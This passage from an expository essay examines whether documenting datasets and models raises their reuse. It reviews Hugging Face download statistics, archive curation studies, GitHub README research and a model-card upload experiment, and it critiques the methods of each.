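The experiment suggests that warning people about a flawed dataset they have to use may achieve less than helping them get a better one. This fits Gebru and colleagues' argument that producers should read the datasheet questions before collecting any data. It also suggests that a card with a vague line such as "the data may contain biases" will do little to correct them. But a good datasheet is more specific than Cowgill and colleagues' reminder. It would have described which people were missing from the sample and why, and engineers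 who understood the technical paper could have used this to choose a correction. A fifth group, given the biased sample and such a datasheet, would have shown whether they did.

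## Are documented datasets reused more?

On Hugging Face, documented datasets get far more downloads than undocumented ones, but it is much harder to tell whether the documentation is the reason. The best evidence comes from one small experiment, which used models instead of datasets.

### Cards and downloads on Hugging Face

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, by Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou, covers all 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card, but 6,578 of the cards were empty. The 7,433 datasets with non-empty cards made up 30.9 per cent of the total and received 95.0 per cent of downloads.

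On average, a documented dataset had about 42 times as many downloads as an undocumented one. But the 82 most popular datasets accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads, so they dominate this average. The table gives the same comparison without them, assuming all 82 had cards.

| Group | Datasets | Share of all downloads | Share per 1,000 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with cards | 7,433 | 95% | 12.8% |
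| With cards, leaving out the top 82 | 7,351 | 15% | 2.0% |
| Without cards | 16,632 | 5% | 0.3% |

Without the top 82 datasets, the ratio falls from 42 to about 7, assuming all 82 had cards. Yang and colleagues report that documented datasets dominate the top of the ranking but don't say whether all 82 were documented. If a few weren't, the ratio for the remaining datasets would be higher, because the undocumented group would lose its most popular members, so 7 is about the lowest it could be. That is still a large gap, though a few popular datasets probably account for much of it too. Comparing medians would give a better idea of the typical dataset.

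Popular datasets also had more complete cards. Hugging Face's template has five main sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for using the data, and additional information. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets with cards but no downloads.

The 86 per cent may be too high. In the top 100 cards, the section on considerations (social impact, biases and other limitations) took up 2.1 per cent of the text, compared with 36.2 per cent for the description and 33.6 per cent for the structure. In a 500-word card, that is about ten words, roughly the same as the nine words in a section that has only the template's "More Information Needed" under each of its three subheadings.

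Two of the paper's other figures also conflict. In one table, 29 per cent of all the cards had the full structure, but in another, only 8 per cent had anything in the considerations section. These figures can't both be true if "filled in" means the same thing in each table. Perhaps the software counted placeholders as content for one table but not for the other.

### What experienced readers thought of the cards

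Five doctoral students with a background in AI rated 150 randomly chosen cards from 0 (absent) to 5 (exceptionally comprehensive). These are their average ratings for six of the seven aspects they considered.

| Aspect | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 2.92 |
| Organisation of the card | 2.82 |
| Structure of the data | 2.70 |
| Comprehensiveness | 2.48 |
| Preprocessing | 1.21 |
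| Guidance on use | 1.14 |

The students also gave each card an overall score, which depended most on comprehensiveness. A card rated one point higher for comprehensiveness tended to score about 0.39 points higher overall, compared with 0.21 for a card rated one point higher for its description. Longer cards seemed more comprehensive. The students agreed fairly well on a sample of 30 cards (a coefficient of 0.76). But they judged the cards without using the datasets, so their ratings can't show whether a good card leads to good reuse.

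Guidance on use received a low rating, even though some producers had added a section on it that the template didn't include. Yang and colleagues tried to estimate this section's effect on downloads by training a language model to predict from a card how the dataset's downloads ranked among datasets created in the same month, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). When they deleted the usage section from the 567 cards that had one, the average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732.

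The paper describes a 1.85 per cent decrease in downloads, but this was a change in a model's predictions, and no real dataset lost any downloads. The model had learned which text tends to accompany popular datasets, which doesn't show that adding such text makes a dataset popular. Only 52 uploaders were responsible for all 567 cards, so the model may partly have learned to recognise their style. The researchers suggest a randomised trial as the next step.

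### Newer figures

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison of downloads since 2023, when Hugging Face had about 25,000 datasets. It reached a million in May 2026. The newer studies measure how complete or long a card is, rather than whether a dataset has one.

*AdaQE-CG* analyzes 6,481 dataset cards from August 2025, all for datasets linked to a research paper. The researchers used a language model to sort each card's contents into 12 fields, then scored the card by how many fields had content and the model's confidence in that content. The score's rank correlation was 0.257 with downloads and 0.182 with likes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

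The correlation between completeness and popularity is 0.257, which the paper calls strong, although correlations below 0.3 are commonly considered weak. Differences in completeness account for about 7 per cent of the variation in download rank. The researchers didn't adjust for a dataset's age, field or producers. Their sample probably also left out most of the neglected uploads that made the gap in 2023 so wide, because few of those would have had an accompanying paper.

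In the largest recent comparison, *Learning From the Best* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues studied models rather than datasets. They started with the 2.67 million models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026 and removed any that were less than 180 days old, were smaller than 300 megabytes or had fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. They then compared the top 10 per cent by monthly downloads with the bottom 80 per cent.

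The median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen popular model would have a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This is a small effect (a Cliff's delta of 0.296). The main results hardly changed when Wu and colleagues removed the 670 models with the most downloads, so they didn't depend on a few hugely popular models. Wu and colleagues recommend longer cards with working code examples, but stress that they have not shown that these cause popularity.

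### How useless cards could look effective

Datasets with cards can have far more downloads on average than those without, even if cards have no effect. A hypothetical platform has 100 famous datasets, each downloaded 10,000 times, and 900 personal uploads, each downloaded ten times. Ninety of the famous datasets and 180 of the personal uploads have cards, but nobody reads the cards. Datasets with cards still average 3,340 downloads, compared with about 147 for those without.

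| | Famous datasets | Personal uploads | Total downloads | Average downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cards | 90 | 180 | 901,800 | 3,340 |
| Without cards | 10 | 720 | 107,200 | 147 |

The documented datasets have 23 times as many downloads on average as undocumented ones. They account for 27 per cent of the platform's datasets and 89 per cent of its downloads, which is close to the real figures for Hugging Face.

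Popular datasets may be better documented partly because more people have a reason to document them. When a dataset has thousands of users, they ask questions, and its producers can save time by answering them in the card. Outsiders can also fill gaps in the card, and they are more likely to do so for a dataset they use. McMillan-Major and colleagues designed the template's placeholder with such contributors in mind.

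Skilled and well-funded teams may also be more likely to both make good datasets and document them well. A large laboratory can afford to publicise its dataset and pay someone to write the card. On Hugging Face, 7,811 accounts had uploaded datasets by March 2023, but only 1,982 of them had written anything in a card. Company accounts had 2,527 of the cards, of which 34 per cent had the full structure, compared with 16 per cent of the 672 cards from individual academics.

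Hugging Face's own staff may have contributed to the pattern. The company accounts include Hugging Face's own, and people other than the producers have added many datasets to the platform, which is why the template has a line for thanking whoever added the dataset. If employees chose which datasets to document, it would make sense for them to start with those that people already used. How many cards they wrote is unknown, because the account that holds a card doesn't show who wrote it.

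Many of the undocumented repositories may be test uploads, backups or private experiments that their owners never expected anyone else to download. These would have few downloads even with a card.

Yang and colleagues compared datasets created in the same month for the same kind of task, and counted downloads of models trained on each dataset as well as downloads of the dataset itself. The more popular datasets still had longer cards, so differences in age and task can't fully explain the correlation. But the comparison doesn't account for the producers' reputation, or for cards that people wrote because a dataset was already popular.

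### Evidence from research archives

Research data archives have been recording how their data is used for much longer than Hugging Face has. Some also employ curators to prepare the data for other researchers.

In *How do properties of data, their curation, and their funding relate to reuse?*, Hemphill, Pienta and colleagues examined 380 studies released between January 2017 and April 2021 by the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research (ICPSR), a large social science archive at the University of Michigan. They counted the people who downloaded each study, so one person's repeated downloads did not inflate the figure. On average, 132 people downloaded each study, and the maximum was 1,790.

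The statistical model controlled for how long each study had been available, how many variables it contained, whether it belonged to a series, whether an institution had produced it, and whether an outside funder had paid for the archiving. With these held constant, studies that had received the most intensive curation had more users, as did studies with more subject terms and those for which staff had added the wording of the survey questions.

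The result for question wording is the most relevant to datasheets, because readers need the wording to interpret the answers. Subject terms probably help mainly by making data easier to find, since more than two-thirds of searches at the archive are for a keyword or phrase. Intensive curation includes work on the data as well as on its description, so documentation alone may not explain its link with use.

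The source of funding mattered at least as much. Data in externally funded collections had over twice as many downloads as data in collections funded by ICPSR's members. Hemphill and colleagues note that outside funding often pays for promotion, which could raise downloads regardless of the documentation's quality. However, funding made no difference for the few studies that ICPSR released with almost no curation.

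This is better evidence than the raw counts from Hugging Face, but it has a similar weakness. ICPSR decides how much to curate a study partly by how much interest it expects. If the curators are good at predicting demand, the most heavily curated data would have more users even if curation had no effect on reuse. The model didn't include a measure of expected interest, so it couldn't adjust for this.

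Two other studies found no clear link. Raffaghelli, in *Do researchers use open research data?*, examined everything on Figshare, a repository where researchers deposit their own data, and used software to score metadata quality. In every discipline, a few datasets attracted most of the attention and the rest were little used. Raffaghelli found no evidence that better metadata went with more use. Quarati (2021), in *Open Government Data*, also found no clear evidence that datasets on government portals were used more when their metadata was better.

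These results deserve as much weight as the positive one from ICPSR. The findings might differ because the studies measured different things. Metadata can score well without being useful, whereas ICPSR's curators were trying to make the data usable. An effect on use is also hard to detect when most datasets have hardly been used.

The presence or absence of a correlation doesn't prove whether documentation affects reuse. For example, producers of obscure datasets might write better metadata because they know that nobody will have heard of their work, which could hide a real benefit.

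### README files on GitHub

GitHub, the main site for sharing code, is another point of comparison because most of its repositories have a README. Users can "star" a repository they like or "fork" it to make their own copy to work on.

Wu and colleagues review several studies of the factors associated with a repository's stars and forks. Prana and colleagues found that other users engaged more with repositories that had more complete READMEs. Fan and colleagues compared 21 features of popular and unpopular repositories for academic AI research, and the popular ones tended to have richer READMEs, with images, links to related repositories and a licence.

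These findings agree with those from Hugging Face but have the same main weakness, which is that successful projects have both more users and more people to write a README. They are also mostly about software. A README can get someone started with a program in minutes using a few lines of code, but someone who has loaded a dataset still has to work out whether it is suitable.

### What download counts miss

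Even a perfect study of downloads would not show whether documentation leads to better reuse. A download is a request for a file, and the number of requests can be a poor guide to the number of users. An automatic test that fetches the bus-stop photographs every night could add 365 downloads a year, depending on how the platform counts, while a company that downloads them once and shares them among 50 engineers would add one.

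Download counts can be a misleading measure of reuse. At ICPSR, studies that people could analyse on the archive's website had 25 per cent fewer downloads than others, after adjustment for other factors. It is more likely that many people used the online analysis tool and no longer needed the files than that the tool put them off.

Documentation could have a similar effect, because an engineer with a good card could reject the bus-stop photographs without downloading them.

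Different measures of popularity also give different answers. In a 2013 dissertation that Hemphill and colleagues discuss, Fear found that some of ICPSR's ten most downloaded studies ranked much lower by citations. Some of the difference may come from teaching, which uses data without producing papers. Among the models that Wu and colleagues examined, the rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36. Compressed versions made up 14.7 per cent of the most liked models and 31.1 per cent of the least liked, but their share hardly differed between the most and least downloaded models.

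Early downloads can also lead to more downloads. Hugging Face lets people sort search results by downloads, so a model or dataset with an early lead becomes easier to find. A card that brings in a few extra users in the first week might therefore have a large long-term effect on downloads, but so might a mention by someone famous.

These counts don't show whether people used the data suitably. Checking this is slow, and no study of Hugging Face, GitHub or the archives attempted it.

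### Adding cards to 42 models

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing model cards and then added cards themselves. The survey covered 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The 32,111 models with cards, about 43 per cent of the total, drew 90.5 per cent of downloads. On average, each had about 13 times as many downloads as a model without a card.

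For the experiment, the researchers chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. Each dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a card for each model, taking 40 minutes on average. The new cards averaged almost 600 words. The team uploaded 26 in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later.

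They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. Some models had far more downloads than others, so they measured changes relative to each model's starting level. They also randomly selected 92 comparison models that met the same criteria and left their cards alone. If downloads across the platform rose or fell for an unrelated reason, downloads of the comparison models should change too. This method, known as difference-in-differences, measures the effect of the cards as the change in the models with new cards minus the change in the comparison models.

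| Week of upload | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval: −1.5 to 5.9) | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) |
| 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) | No significant change |

The cards uploaded in the later week seem to have increased downloads (p = 0.01), while those uploaded in the earlier week made no detectable difference. Liang and colleagues describe the overall effect as moderate and suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have reduced downloads after the earlier upload.

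Thanksgiving doesn't convincingly explain the difference. It fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and should also have affected the comparison models, which were included to account for such things. If the cards had the same effect in both batches, the intervals in the table suggest that a difference this large would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Something else probably differed between the batches. The later one had only 16 models, so one or two that happened to become popular that month could have raised its average considerably.

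The researchers write that they "sampled" the 42 models, but they don't say they chose at random which models would receive cards. If the employee preferred models that seemed interesting or easy to describe, those models might have gained users anyway. In the journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, the team left the experiment out of the abstract and moved the results to a supplementary figure, which seems appropriate for such a mixed result.

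In the survey, models with cards had 13 times as many downloads as those without, but in the experiment, adding cards raised downloads by a factor of 1.3 in one batch and not at all in the other. Cards may have larger effects over several years, or for little-known models. But for models that already had users, most of the 13-fold gap probably had other causes.

### Would the result hold for datasets?

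The experiment is only weak evidence about datasets. Someone can often try a model within minutes by copying a few lines of code from its card, so a new card could plausibly raise downloads within weeks. Choosing a dataset may be part of planning a project that takes months, in which case three weeks would be too short to see much change.

Datasets also differ from models in that much of what matters about them isn't in their files, whereas an employee who didn't build a model can learn a good deal about it by running it and reading its code. Cards that outsiders write in 40 minutes would probably help people find and load a dataset more than judge it.

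A similar experiment on datasets would be feasible. A platform could choose several hundred moderately popular datasets without cards and have someone write a card for each. It would publish a randomly selected half of the cards at once and the rest a year later. If downloads varied as much across datasets as they seem to have across the later batch of models, the researchers would need about 220 datasets in each half for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase in downloads.

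Writing 440 cards at 40 minutes each would take one person about 300 hours. Cards based on interviews with the producers would take much longer, since one of Google's teams needed about 20 hours for a single card. The researchers could then ask a sample of the people who downloaded datasets from each half what they used the data for. Experts who didn't know which datasets had cards could judge whether each dataset was suitable for that use.
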